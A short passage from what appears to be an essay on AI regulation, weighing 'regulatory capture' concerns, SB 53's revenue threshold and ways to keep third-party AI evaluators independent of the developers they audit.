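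David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a team of evaluators more easily than a new rival can, and a company that helps draft the law can make sure its own practices already comply. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by limiting its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an audit requirement could do the same.

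A licence would not make evaluators independent if developers could still choose and pay them, as French companies with a mission usually choose and pay their verifiers. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. It would still face the shortage Karnofsky described of qualified people without ties to the developers.
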